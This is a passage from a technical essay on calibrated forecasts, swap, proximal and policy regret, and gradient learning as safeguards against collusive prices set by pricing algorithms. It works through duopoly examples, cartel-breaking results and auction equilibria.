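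In a more extreme case, Kleinberg and colleagues start with a constant forecast of 50% for an event that happens half the time, then move each round's forecast towards the actual outcome by a different tiny amount. The new forecasts are all slightly better, and no user gains noticeably by ignoring them. But each value now occurs only once, so the event's frequency at that value is 0% or 100%, and the calibration error jumps from zero to about half the number of rounds.

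Calibration can also be too weak a requirement because, as Noarov and colleagues point out, a constant forecast can be calibrated and useless. In the cycle of 20 rounds at 5 and one at 100, a seller that always gives the rare price a probability of 1/21 is calibrated. It charges about 95.5 every time and earns 94.5 per cycle. If it could tell when the rare round was coming, it could earn about 153 per cycle with the best replies. Its swap regret is still zero, because it never changes its price and so shows no ability to tell the rounds apart.

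Full calibration also becomes much harder to achieve as the number of possible outcomes grows, so researchers have looked for weaker conditions that still protect decision-makers.

Kleinberg and colleagues define the U-calibration error as the largest external regret that any user with bounded payoffs could have from following the forecasts. All such users therefore have low external regret if and only if this error is low. A low error does not guarantee low swap regret.

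Suppose a rival on the coarse grid charges 2 for ten rounds and then 5 for ten more. The seller forecasts a 30% chance of 5 in each of the first ten rounds and a 70% chance in each of the last ten. These forecasts are too cautious, but they always give the higher probability to the price the rival charges, so no user would do better with a constant forecast of 50%. The seller charges 3 in the first ten rounds and 4 in the last ten, earning 37.3 in total, compared with 34.5 for the best fixed price. But it would have earned 1.9 more by charging 2 instead of 3.

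If all players follow U-calibrated forecasts, their play is thus only sure to approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Playing best replies adds some protection. It would rule out the cycle of 5 and 100, since 100 is never a best reply to that cycle. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) adds that some users may still prefer to run their own algorithms, because a forecast made for everybody can leave them with more regret than necessary.

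Under decision calibration, as defined in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021), forecasts must let every user in a chosen class correctly calculate the average loss from its decisions. When the class contains all users with a given number of actions, this means that forecasts must match outcomes on average over the cases in which a user takes each action. The seller with the two wrong forecasts passes this test for itself. Merging 60% and 80% into 70% would make its forecasts fully calibrated without changing any action, and Zhao and colleagues prove that such a merger is always possible for a given user. But with the original forecasts, a user who bets on High only above 70% would bet in the wrong five rounds.

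Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on a model that classifies images of skin lesions into seven categories, with a hospital deciding whether to treat. The hospital's actual losses were generally much greater than it would have expected from the model's probabilities. After the researchers adjusted the probabilities, the expected and actual losses almost matched.

One regret guarantee for decision calibration compares a user's decisions with those that suit other users in the class. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) calls this "type regret" and proves that decision calibration also keeps swap regret low. Both results assume that cases come from a fixed population, which fits poorly with a market where rivals adapt. Noarov and colleagues remove this assumption. Their algorithm takes a list of users with known payoffs. For each user and action, it keeps the forecasts right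 on average over the rounds in which that user would take that action, whatever the opponent does. Every user on the list then has vanishing swap regret. If the list includes all the players, their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

Roth and Shi make forecasts that work for all users without knowing anyone's payoffs. When there is a single event to forecast, the forecasts that lead a user to any given action form an interval, so forecasts only need to be right on average over every interval. The two wrong forecasts fail this test on the interval from 70% to 100%, where the user with the 70% threshold loses money.

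A seller that forecasts which of 15 prices its rival will charge faces a harder problem, because the forecast has 14 dimensions. For more than two dimensions, Roth and Shi's main result assumes that users respond gradually to changes in the forecast. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes only an upper limit on the number of actions a user has. Its algorithm controls the total error for every way that such a user's best replies could divide up the possible forecasts.

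| Condition | Regret it controls | Play if every player meets it and best responds |
|---|---|---|
| Full calibration | Swap regret of all users | Correlated equilibria |
| U-calibration | External regret of all users | Coarse correlated equilibria |
| Decision calibration | Swap regret of the chosen users | Correlated equilibria, if all players are among them |
| Forecasts for all users | Swap regret of all users, up to a set number of actions in high dimensions | Correlated equilibria |

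Forecasting becomes easier when we limit the users or their actions, or accept a different measure of error. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure miscalibration by the largest swap regret that any user with bounded payoffs could have. According to *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), this measure is zero exactly when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But a forecaster can reduce everyone's swap regret faster than it can reduce the ordinary calibration error.

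### Calibration from swap regret

The implication also runs backwards. Treat each possible forecast $p$ of an event as an action, and let its loss be $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. In the rounds with forecast $p$, the best substitute is the actual frequency $\rho_p$, and switching to it would have reduced the total loss by exactly $N_p(p-\rho_p)^2$. Hence

$$R_{\text{swap}} = \sum_p N_p\,(p-\rho_p)^2.$$

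The right-hand side is a squared version of the calibration error. Dividing it by the number of rounds and taking the square root gives an upper limit on the ordinary calibration error per round. A forecaster is therefore calibrated if its swap regret per round goes to zero.

Foster and Vohra's algorithm already works this way. It chooses from a finite list of forecasts and tracks the regret for not having replaced each forecast with each of the others. It then sets the forecasts' probabilities so that, if probability flowed between them in proportion to these regrets, each forecast would gain as much as it lost. Blum and Mansour use a stationary distribution to balance their learners' outputs in much the same way.

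Other losses produce calibrated forecasts of other quantities. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (Hu, Schneider and Wu, 2026) uses the absolute error $|p-y|$ to obtain calibrated forecasts of a median, and a version that penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently to obtain forecasts of other quantiles. A seller could use such forecasts of demand to decide how much stock to hold.

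*High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) handles forecasts with many dimensions by generalizing the squared loss and applying TreeSwap, a recent swap-regret algorithm. In each round, the resulting program draws its forecast at random from averages of past outcomes over different periods. Fishelson and Mohri's algorithm is even simpler. After every round, it stores a weighted average of past outcomes, with weights of 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on going back in time, then draws its next forecast from the stored averages using the same weights.

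An agent that best responds to calibrated forecasts has low swap regret, so no calibration algorithm can be faster than the known lower bounds for swap regret allow. Fishelson and colleagues use this argument to prove that, with many possible outcomes, the number of rounds needed for calibration must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

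## The case that no criterion for single agents is enough

In a duopoly, low swap regret guarantees competitive prices only if both sellers have it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study the case where one seller deploys a no-regret program and the other uses any strategy that earns it at least as much as picking prices at random. They show that buyers then pay a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however fine the price grid. This happens even if the second seller never reacts to the first and so cannot threaten it.

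### How random prices pull a learner up

In the earlier winner-takes-all market, sellers have no costs and choose among the ten prices 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. A monopolist would charge 1, but in the equilibria of the stage game no seller charges more than 0.2, and each earns at most 0.10 a round.

Seller 1 runs a program with vanishing regret. Seller 2 draws its price from the same distribution in every round, whatever seller 1 does. The same price is therefore seller 1's best reply in every round, and seller 1 must charge it in almost every round for its regret to vanish. This holds whether the program minimizes external or swap regret. The table shows seller 1's average profit against two such distributions.

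| Seller 1's price | Seller 2 draws all ten prices equally often | Seller 2 charges 1 (40%), 0.6 (30%) or 0.4 (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.170 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.260 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | **0.275** | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.270 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.245 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.135 | **0.36** |
| 1.0 | 0.050 | 0.20 |

When seller 2 draws its price uniformly at random, seller 1 settles on a price of 0.5. Seller 2 then sells only when it draws 0.5 or less, and earns an average of 0.125 a round, which is already more than it could earn in a competitive equilibrium. Buyers pay 0.40 on average.

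The second distribution works better. Seller 1 settles at 0.9 and earns 0.36, seller 2 earns 0.30, and buyers pay 0.66. Seller 2 never sells anything at a price of 1, but it charges 1 often enough to make 0.9 worthwhile for seller 1 and undercuts with 0.6 or 0.4 in the other rounds.

Seller 1 always gains too. If seller 2 earns an average of $c$ per round, it must charge at least $c/2$ in at least a fraction $c/2$ of rounds, because otherwise its average profit would be below $c$. A fixed price of $c/2$ would therefore earn seller 1 at least $c^2/8$, and a no-regret seller does at least as well as any fixed price.

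The constants in these proofs are tiny. For uniform random pricing, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues guarantee seller 2 only about 1% of the monopoly profit. The real effect is much larger, and it is easy to calculate if sellers can charge any price between 0 and 1. Let seller 2 draw its price $X$ so that

$$\Pr(X \ge p) = \frac{v}{p} \quad \text{for } p \text{ between } v \text{ and } 1,$$

which means that it charges exactly 1 with probability $v$. Seller 1 then earns about $v$ from any price in this range, and a little extra weight on the top price is enough to make it settle just below 1. Seller 2 earns

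$$\int_v^1 p\cdot\frac{v}{p^2}\,dp = v\ln\frac1v.$$

This is largest at $v = 1/e$, where each seller earns $1/e$ and buyers pay $2/e$, or about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found almost the same figure numerically on grids of up to 200 prices. The price distribution is the same one from which the two sellers drew a common price in the earlier example of a collusive CCE, but now only one seller has to know about it.

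### High prices without threats or mistakes

The high prices in this case rest on neither reward and punishment, which some economists require before they call prices collusive, nor a failure to optimize, to which those economists tend to attribute other high prices. Suppose seller 1 minimizes swap regret and seller 2 uses its best fixed distribution. Neither can then gain by switching to another algorithm, apart from an amount per round that goes to zero. Seller 1 is playing its best reply to a fixed distribution. Seller 2 cannot do better because a learner without swap regret cannot be manipulated, so no other plan beats committing to the best distribution. The pair is therefore in a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose algorithms instead of prices.

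The result also holds for logit demand if buyers must buy from one of the two sellers. Like the price cycle of 5 and 100, it depends on total sales not falling as prices rise, so the figure of 0.74 does not necessarily apply to a market where buyers can choose not to buy.

An obvious reply is that seller 2 fails the tests of external regret, swap regret and domination avoidance. While seller 1 charges 0.9, a price of 0.8 would earn seller 2 0.80 a round instead of 0.30. Its external regret is therefore 0.50 a round, and its swap regret is at least as high. Seller 2 is not domination-avoiding either, because seller 1 charges 0.9 in almost every round, and in those rounds 0.8 would have earned more than any of seller 2's three prices. Hartline takes this view in Quanta Magazine, arguing that "collusion is a two-way thing" and that a single seller must always be able to avoid it, and would ban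 every pricing algorithm that lacks the no-swap-regret property. Aaron Roth, who worked on the result with Arunachaleswaran, answers that one way to have regret is "just to be kind of dumb", and that this has not been illegal.

Hartline is right that the example does not refute the theorem about swap regret, but the problem then becomes whether both sellers will comply.

### Whether both sellers will comply

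Suppose each seller in the ten-price market can either minimize swap regret or draw from the three prices 1, 0.6 and 0.4. The table gives the profits of seller 1 and seller 2.

| | Seller 2 minimizes swap regret | Seller 2 draws from three prices |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 minimizes swap regret | at most 0.10 each | 0.36, 0.30 |
| Seller 1 draws from three prices | 0.30, 0.36 | 0.28, 0.28 |

A seller can at least triple its profit by pricing at random when its rival complies, though it earns more by complying when its rival prices at random. So in the stable outcome, exactly one seller complies. The compliant seller has no reason to report the other, because it earns more than three times what it would if both complied. Without enforcement, it would be unwise to count on both sellers complying.

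Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, simulated a richer version of this choice. They trained 1,000 Q-learning programs in the standard logit market and sorted them by how well they colluded with their training partner and how well they held up against an opponent that exploits them. Two sellers each picked a category of program and a learning rate. Programs that had not trained together then played each other for 10,000 rounds, which is about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

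When both sellers had a cost of 1, in one equilibrium of this choice, both picked programs that colluded well but were easy to exploit, and let them learn fast. Profits then rose about 70% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. In another equilibrium, where the sellers randomized their choices, profits rose about 50% of the way. When both costs were 0.8, the sellers could also settle on less collusive programs.

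But when the sellers' costs were unequal, at 1 and 0.8, the lower-cost seller nearly always picked a less collusive program and high prices did not last. Calvano and colleagues had found substantial collusion with even more unequal costs, but in their experiments both sellers had to use the same settings.

Luo and colleagues ran a smaller test with the language model GPT-5 mini, using four prices and 50 rounds. Two choices of prompt were equilibria, and both led to nearly full collusion. Each of these prompts contained a history of play against a cooperative partner. Without any history or strategic advice, the model mostly priced competitively.

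None of the available strategies guarantees vanishing regret against an adaptive rival, so the study does not show whether a seller would reject a compliant program. It does suggest that sellers who choose their software carefully and without talking to each other may still choose software that colludes.

A regulator might hope to get by with a weaker demand on the second seller. Maiti and colleagues prove that vanishing external regret is not enough, even if the first seller has no swap regret. A calculation with prices between 0 and 1 shows how this can happen. Let seller 1's price $a$ vary according to the distribution above with $v \approx 0.18$, and suppose seller 2 can anticipate it. In 37% of rounds, seller 2 charges slightly more than $a$ and lets seller 1 have the market. In the rest it undercuts, with prices spread between $a/e$ and $a$ so that

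$$\Pr(\text{seller 2 charges at least } p) = \frac{a}{e\,p}.$$

For each price $a$ that seller 1 charges, no other price would have earned it more in the rounds where it charged $a$, so it has no swap regret. Seller 2 earns about 0.18 a round, exactly what its best fixed price would have earned, so it has no external regret. Buyers pay about 0.36 on average, although the competitive price is zero. Maiti and colleagues leave open whether every no-swap-regret program has a partner that can produce this outcome with it.

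### Mixed populations in larger markets

With three or more sellers, partial compliance helps much more. Maiti and colleagues prove that in the winner-takes-all market, two sellers without swap regret are enough to bring the price down to cost. When one of the two charges the highest price that either ever charges, it can make a sale only if the other charges the same price, and then only half a sale at most. It would therefore earn more by going one step lower, unless the price is already near cost. The argument does not depend on what the remaining sellers do.

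In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) study what happens when one seller leaves a cartel of AI agents. The $N$ agents start in an equilibrium of the repeated game, possibly at the monopoly price of 1. One seller then switches to a learner with no external regret, while the others keep their strategies. The learner represents a person who sets prices by hand.

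The bound on the price has a short derivation. Since the agents were in equilibrium, the seller cannot gain by switching. If it was the least profitable of the $N$, it therefore earns at most $1/N$ afterwards. Let $v$ be what it earns. Its rivals' lowest price can exceed $p$ in at most a share $v/p$ of the rounds, or else always charging $p$ would have earned it more than $v$. The average market price is then at most

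$$v + \int_v^1 \frac{v}{p}\,dp = v\left(1+\ln\frac1v\right),$$

and with $v = 1/N$ this is $(1+\ln N)/N$. For other sellers with no more than the median profit, the bound is the same up to a constant factor.

| Sellers | Highest average price after the least profitable one switches |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.06 |

A human competitor therefore helps little in a duopoly but can undermine a large cartel. If $M$ sellers switch, the earlier cap of $M\,e^{1-M}$ for sellers without external regret limits the price, whatever the others do. Two sellers without external regret can therefore still leave the price at 74% of the monopoly level, whereas two sellers without swap regret would bring it down to cost. This is a strong argument for requiring no swap regret, the stricter criterion, in markets where not everyone complies.

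There are two exceptions. The first is when the most profitable seller switches. The other agents may have been threatening only one another while letting this seller take the whole market at a price just below 1, and it can keep doing so after the switch. The second is when the other agents notice that a seller has switched and settle into a new equilibrium around it. Collina and colleagues prove that the price can then stay close to 1 however many sellers there are. More capable agents seem likely to notice a switch, so the bound for a single switch may not hold for them.

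### Harm that is already an equilibrium

Some harm would remain even if every agent met a criterion for single agents. Suppose two sellers each choose every morning which of two towns to serve. They compete and earn 1 each if they choose the same town, but each has a monopoly if they choose different towns.

| | Seller 2 serves North | Seller 2 serves South |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 serves North | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |
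| Seller 1 serves South | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |

If seller 1 always serves North and seller 2 always serves South, neither has any external or swap regret, neither plays a dominated action, and each can forecast the other perfectly. But buyers in both towns pay the monopoly price, just as they would if the sellers had illegally agreed to divide the market.

Ordinary learners are likely to end up with one seller serving North and the other serving South. If seller 1 happens to have served North slightly more often, South will have worked better for seller 2. As seller 2 moves towards South, North becomes even better for seller 1. A stricter version of regret would not help if it still held the other player's actions fixed, because in a Nash equilibrium neither player can gain by changing only its own actions.

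Unequal costs lead to a milder version of the problem. Suppose that in the winner-takes-all market seller 1 has no production costs, while each unit costs seller 2 0.5. Seller 1 can charge just under 0.5 forever without violating the criteria. Maiti and colleagues simulated two swap-regret learners in such markets for ten million rounds. Seller 1's most common price was close to 0.5 when seller 2's cost was 0.5. When seller 2's cost was 1, that price was about 0.8 and changed with the learning rates. The price buyers pay can therefore depend on details of the software even when neither seller has swap regret.

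### Cooperation worth keeping

The criteria can also rule out too much. Two fishing companies share a lake, and each uses a program to decide whether to take a small or a large catch. The table gives the profit of the company on the left.

| | Other takes a small catch | Other takes a large catch |
|---|---|---|
| Small catch | 8 | 2 |
| Large catch | 9 | 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the earlier example of two sellers choosing between a High and a Medium price, with a small catch in place of High. A large catch earns more whatever the other company does, so low external regret, low swap regret and avoiding dominated actions all lead both companies to take large catches and earn 5 instead of 8. A regulator wants the equivalent result from the sellers, but here it harms both the companies and the lake.

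*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which players who minimize external regret end up earning 0.2 each. If both played tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, they would earn 0.6 each, but their external regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Regret depends only on the players' own payoffs, which are identical in these two games. The games differ in what happens to buyers or fish. A designer therefore has to decide in advance where a criterion should apply, which requires knowing who else the agents' actions affect.

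### Counting how the others would have reacted

Policy regret, which counts how the other players would have reacted, seems to offer a way to keep cooperation. Let $b^t(a')$ be what they would have played in round $t$ if the agent had played $a'$ in every round. Then

$$R_{\text{pol}} = \max_{a'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\big(a', b^t(a')\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a^t,b^t).$$

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) calls policy regret "the natural benchmark for strategic adaptive opponents", and the lake example shows why. Suppose the other company plays tit-for-tat. A company that always takes a small catch earns 8 a year. If it had always taken a large one, it would have earned 9 in the first year and 5 in every year after that, so it has no policy regret, but its external regret is 1 a year. A company that keeps its external regret low has to take large catches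 almost every year, so it earns about 5 a year and has a policy regret of about 3 a year. No strategy keeps both measures low against this opponent.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that the two measures can conflict in this way, but that the conflict disappears if both players use stable algorithms with no external regret. An algorithm is stable if a change in the last few rounds barely alters what it does next. Multiplicative weights and Exp3 are both stable. Two companies that run them also have no policy regret, but they still take large catches, so low policy regret allows cooperation but does not cause it.

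Low policy regret permits collusion in the same way. If the two companies are sellers and a High price takes the place of the small catch, two tit-for-tat sellers can charge High forever without policy regret. Arora and colleagues show that low policy regret allows every coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) and other outcomes too, so it is an even weaker safeguard against high prices than low external regret.

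Testing for policy regret would not catch the seller with random prices either. If seller 2 had charged any fixed price above 0.2, seller 1 would have learned to undercut it. A fixed price of 0.2 or less would have earned seller 2 at most 0.10 a round, less than the 0.30 it did earn. Seller 2 therefore has no policy regret, and neither does seller 1, because seller 2 never reacts to anything.

In the definition above, the alternatives are single fixed actions. Liu and colleagues define Repeated Policy Regret, which also allows alternatives that respond to the history of play, such as tit-for-tat. They prove that an algorithm can keep this regret low only if the alternatives change slowly over time and both the alternatives and the opponents gradually forget the past. An opponent's memory matters because one opponent might take large catches forever if the learner's first catch is large, while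 another might do so if it is small. Without information about which opponent it faces, a learner cannot be sure of avoiding permanent punishment.

When all players can minimize the new measure, or a simplified version of it, they can learn certain equilibria of the repeated game in which every threat is credible. In experiments, Liu and colleagues found more cooperation and higher payoffs in games such as Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best by going after a stag together but each can safely catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium of a single round, so the other criteria allow it too, and the gain comes from reaching it more often. This is an advantage for a designer who wants agents to cooperate, but in a pricing game, the equilibrium with higher payoffs for the players costs buyers more.

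## Whether gradient training gives more than external regret

Few developers write programs that minimize swap regret. Most learning software relies on gradient steps, which change a program's numbers slightly in the direction that raises its reward fastest. Two kinds of agent learn this way. A gradient learner takes a step after every round of play, so it keeps changing its action, such as a price. A trained network takes its gradient steps before it enters the market, and its weights stay fixed afterwards. Researchers have long known that gradient learners have vanishing external regret, and recent work shows that they achieve more than that. Most of these results do not apply to trained networks.

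### Proximal regret

Let the agent choose an action $x$ from a bounded convex set, such as an interval of prices. After round $t$ it computes the slope $g_t$ of its payoff at $x_t$, with the others' actions held fixed, and moves to

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\,[\,x_t + \eta\, g_t\,],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ returns the nearest allowed action.

Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria*, compare such an agent with a large family of deviations. Each deviation comes from a penalty function $f$ and replaces $x$ by the action $y$ that minimizes

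$$f(y) + \tfrac12 \lVert y - x\rVert^2 .$$

The deviation therefore moves towards actions with a low penalty, but not too far from the action it replaces. Proximal regret is what the agent would have gained from the best deviation of this kind. For a seller that sets one price, some examples are:

| Penalty $f(y)$ | Resulting deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 at 1.47, infinite elsewhere | Always charge 1.47 |
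| 0 up to 1.60, infinite above | Charge 1.60 wherever the price was higher |
| $0.05\,y$ | Charge 0.05 less every time |
| $(y-1.47)^2/18$ | Move every price a tenth of the way to 1.47 |

External regret allows only deviations like the one in the first row.

The proof that gradient steps keep proximal regret low takes only a few lines. Let $M(x)$ be the minimum value of the expression above, and let $y_t$ be the action that attains it for $x_t$. Since $y_t$ is also a candidate in the minimization for $x_{t+1}$, and since moving to the nearest allowed action never increases the distance to another allowed action,

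$$M(x_{t+1}) \le f(y_t) + \tfrac12\lVert x_t + \eta g_t - y_t\rVert^2 = M(x_t) - \eta\, g_t\cdot(y_t - x_t) + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\lVert g_t\rVert^2 .$$

If the payoff is concave in the agent's own action, the deviation would have gained at most $g_t\cdot(y_t-x_t)$ in round $t$. Every gain therefore lowers $M$, apart from the small last term. $M$ can vary by at most $D^2/2$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two actions. Adding up the rounds, with slopes of at most $G$ and $\eta = D/(G\sqrt T)$, gives a total regret of at most $DG\sqrt T$. This equals the classical bound for external regret, and it holds for all penalties at once.

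Cai and colleagues also characterize the deviations of this form. With a single price, they are the rules that never reverse the order of two prices. In the cycle of 5 and 100, the best swap replaces 5 with 3.93 and 100 with 95.45, which preserves the order. So the cycle's proximal regret equals its swap regret of 2.5 a round, although its external regret is zero.

### Exactness and circulation

Soleymani, Farina and Jaillet (2026), in *Exact-Form Regret for Gradient Descent, Mirror Descent and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader*, ask exactly which deviations a gradient learner controls. Let $\phi(x)$ be the action that replaces $x$. The deviation is exact if its displacement is the gradient of some function $\Psi$, called a potential:

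$$x - \phi(x) = \nabla\Psi(x).$$

If we picture $\Psi$ as a landscape, the deviation always moves the agent straight downhill. When the deviation would have been profitable, the payoff slope points partly in the same direction, so the gradient step also takes the agent downhill. This cannot go on forever in a bounded landscape. If $L$ limits how quickly the gradient of $\Psi$ changes, the regret is at most

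$$\frac{\Psi(x_1)-\Psi(x_{T+1})}{\eta} + \frac{3L\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^T \lVert g_t\rVert^2 ,$$

which is again of order $\sqrt T$ for a suitable step size.

When an agent sets one price, every smooth rule is exact, because every continuous function of one variable has an antiderivative. When it chooses two or more numbers, some rules are not exact. Suppose an agent picks a point $(x_1,x_2)$ in a disc of radius 1. The rule that swaps the coordinates, replacing $(x_1,x_2)$ by $(x_2,x_1)$, is exact, with potential $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$. A quarter turn, which replaces $(x_1,x_2)$ by $(-x_2,x_1)$, is not exact. Its displacement is $(x_1+x_2,\;x_2-x_1)$, which is not a gradient because the derivative of the first component with respect to $x_2$ is 1, while the derivative of the second with respect to $x_1$ is −1. For a gradient, these would be equal.

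An adversary can exploit this difference. Suppose the agent starts on the edge of the disc, and the adversary always gives the highest payoff to the point a quarter turn ahead of the agent. With a step size of 0.1, the agent moves about 5.7 degrees towards that point each round and the adversary moves the point by the same amount, so the agent circles the disc about once every 63 rounds. The table shows the payoffs at four positions along the circle.

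| Agent's position | Point that pays most | Agent earns | Exchange would earn | Quarter turn would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | (1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The gains and losses from the exchange cancel over a lap, as they do for any fixed point. The quarter turn gains 1 in every round, so regret against it grows in proportion to time. The difference comes from circulation, Soleymani and colleagues' term for the displacement added up along a closed loop. Circulation is zero for every exact deviation. They prove that if it is nonzero on some loop, an adversary can cause linear regret by driving a gradient learner with a small step size around that loop.

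### When the result is a correlated equilibrium

If every player is a gradient learner with concave payoffs, play approaches the set of distributions from which no player gains by any smooth exact deviation. Soleymani and colleagues prove that these distributions are the same as the correlated equilibria (CE) when every player chooses from an interval and payoffs are continuous. They prove the same equivalence for distributions that put weight on only finitely many combinations of actions. The two sets can differ when actions are two-dimensional, as in a game where both players choose the same random point in a disc.

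The result about finitely many combinations does not show that gradient learners always reach a CE, even though any record of play contains finitely many actions. An exact deviation that treats neighbouring points very differently needs a potential whose gradient changes abruptly, so $L$ is large and the regret bound is weak. As play fills in the space between the points, the bound may never become useful. For example, the agent circling the disc visits more and more points, and its regret against the quarter turn never shrinks.

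The result for intervals is more useful because it covers a seller that sets one price. If profit is continuous and concave in that price, sellers that take gradient steps reach the same set of outcomes as sellers that minimize swap regret, without Blum and Mansour's construction. Profit meets both conditions in the market with linear demand, but low external regret already guarantees the competitive price there, so the stronger result adds nothing.

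In the standard logit market, profit is continuous but not always concave. A seller's profit is concave in its price only where $(p-c)(1-2q) \le 2\mu$. With the usual values and a rival at 1.47, this fails above about 1.80. The theorem therefore does not apply to the whole range of prices, but a direct argument does. The slope of a seller's profit is

$$q\left(1 - \frac{(p-c)(1-q)}{\mu}\right).$$

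When both sellers charge the same price above 1.47, the slope is negative. If one charges more than the other, its share $q$ is smaller and the expression in brackets is even lower. So the more expensive seller cuts its price whenever it is above 1.47. The cheaper one may raise its price, but if the steps are small, it stops below its rival's price. Below 1.47 the same argument works in reverse, so both prices converge to 1.47. With a step size of 0.1, two sellers that start at 1.78 are at about 1.57 after ten rounds and 1.50 after twenty.

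This result is reassuring for a very simple pricing program, but it requires the correct slope of the program's own profit. If a seller estimates the slope from a faulty model of demand, its prices can still drift upwards.

Continuity matters even more than concavity. Suppose the cheaper of two sellers serves the whole market, neither has costs, and buyers demand $1-p$ units at price $p$. The more expensive seller sells nothing and would still sell nothing after a tiny price cut, so the slope of its profit is zero and it keeps its price. The cheaper seller's slope is $1-2p$, which is positive below 0.5, so it raises its price. If its price passes its rival's, the rival becomes the cheaper seller and starts raising its own price. Two sellers that both start below 0.5 therefore climb to the monopoly price of 0.5, because the slope doesn't reflect the jump in sales from undercutting. Their external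 regret is high, but the regret guarantee doesn't cover a payoff with a jump.

### Gradient steps on probabilities

A seller can avoid this problem by taking gradient steps on the probabilities of the prices in a grid. After each round, it raises each price's probability in proportion to what that price would have earned, then moves to the nearest valid list of probabilities. Expected profit is linear in the probabilities, so the concavity condition always holds, even when profit jumps as the price changes. But a list of 15 probabilities has 14 dimensions, which is more than enough for circulation.

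Ahunbay and Bichler (2025), in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, work out what such sellers achieve. Their play approaches the semicoarse correlated equilibria, which include every CE and form a subset of the coarse correlated equilibria (CCE). In a semicoarse equilibrium, no player gains from either of two types of deviation:

- choose a set of actions, and replace each of them by a uniformly random draw from all the others;
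- arrange some actions in a circle, and replace each by one of its two neighbours with equal probability.

The first type includes every fixed action, because the set may contain all actions but one. Neither type includes the ordinary swap that replaces High with Medium and leaves the other actions unchanged. Ahunbay and Bichler show that for any linear rule outside the class, there is a game in which gradient dynamics can cycle forever with regret against that rule.

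The six-round pattern in the small market passes all of these tests, although its swap regret is 4. Replacing High with a random draw from Low and Medium earns $(7+9)/2 = 8$ on average, the same as High earned. Exchanging High and Medium gains 1 in each High round but loses 3 in each Medium round. The other deviations gain nothing either. But gradient learners would not stay in this pattern. Medium earns more than High in every round, so High's probability falls to zero, and then Medium's does too. The general guarantee is therefore weaker than what gradient steps achieve in this market.

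The guarantee is much more informative when the cheapest seller takes the whole market. Suppose two sellers with no costs both charge 1, the top price on a grid of ten, and buyers purchase one unit in total at any price. Each seller earns 0.5. If one instead draws its price at random from 0.1 to 0.9, it makes every sale and still earns 0.5 on average. The random draw is better if there are three sellers, because each then earns only a third at the common price. It is also better with two sellers if the profit function is strictly concave, as when demand is $1-p$, because lower prices then earn more than a proportional share of the profit at the common price.

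Ahunbay and Bichler prove that if at least two sellers share the lowest cost and profit is strictly concave in the market price, every outcome in a semicoarse equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. At least two of the lowest-cost sellers then charge either their cost or one grid step more. If three sellers share the lowest cost, weak concavity is enough, which covers constant demand.

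When two sellers face demand of $1-p$ and choose prices on a grid with steps of 0.02, buyers therefore end up paying at most 0.02. In the same market, sellers that take gradient steps on the price itself can end up at 0.50. Knowing that a program "uses gradient descent" therefore helps a regulator little unless the regulator also knows which numbers the program updates.

The theorem does not cover two sellers with constant demand, where the result depends on how the price grid is spaced. Ahunbay and Bichler found semicoarse equilibria far from the competitive outcome on an even grid, but the numerical solutions stayed close to that outcome when the high prices were more closely spaced. Spacing matters because a uniform draw depends on how many prices lie in each part of the range. CE and CCE do not have this weakness, since adding copies of an action leaves them unchanged.

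Multiplicative weights is also a gradient method, but its steps act on the logarithms of the probabilities, so it controls a different set of deviations. One such deviation multiplies each action's probability by a factor fixed for that action, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Soleymani and colleagues give a deviation for which mirror descent, the general form of such methods, has regret of order $\sqrt T$, while the closely related follow-the-regularized-leader can have linear regret. The two methods make the same choices until they reach the boundary of the action set.

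### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. This is like the winner-takes-all pricing game with constant demand, except that the highest bid wins instead of the lowest price. *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) proves that in every CE, a bidder with the highest value wins and pays at least the second-highest value. In a CCE, the price can fall to 26% of that value with two bidders, and to 59% with three bidders who value the item equally.

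A CCE can also give the item to the bidder who values it less. Feldman and colleagues show that with two bidders, the item's expected value to the winner can be as low as 81% of its value to the bidder who values it more, even if neither bids more than the item is worth to them.

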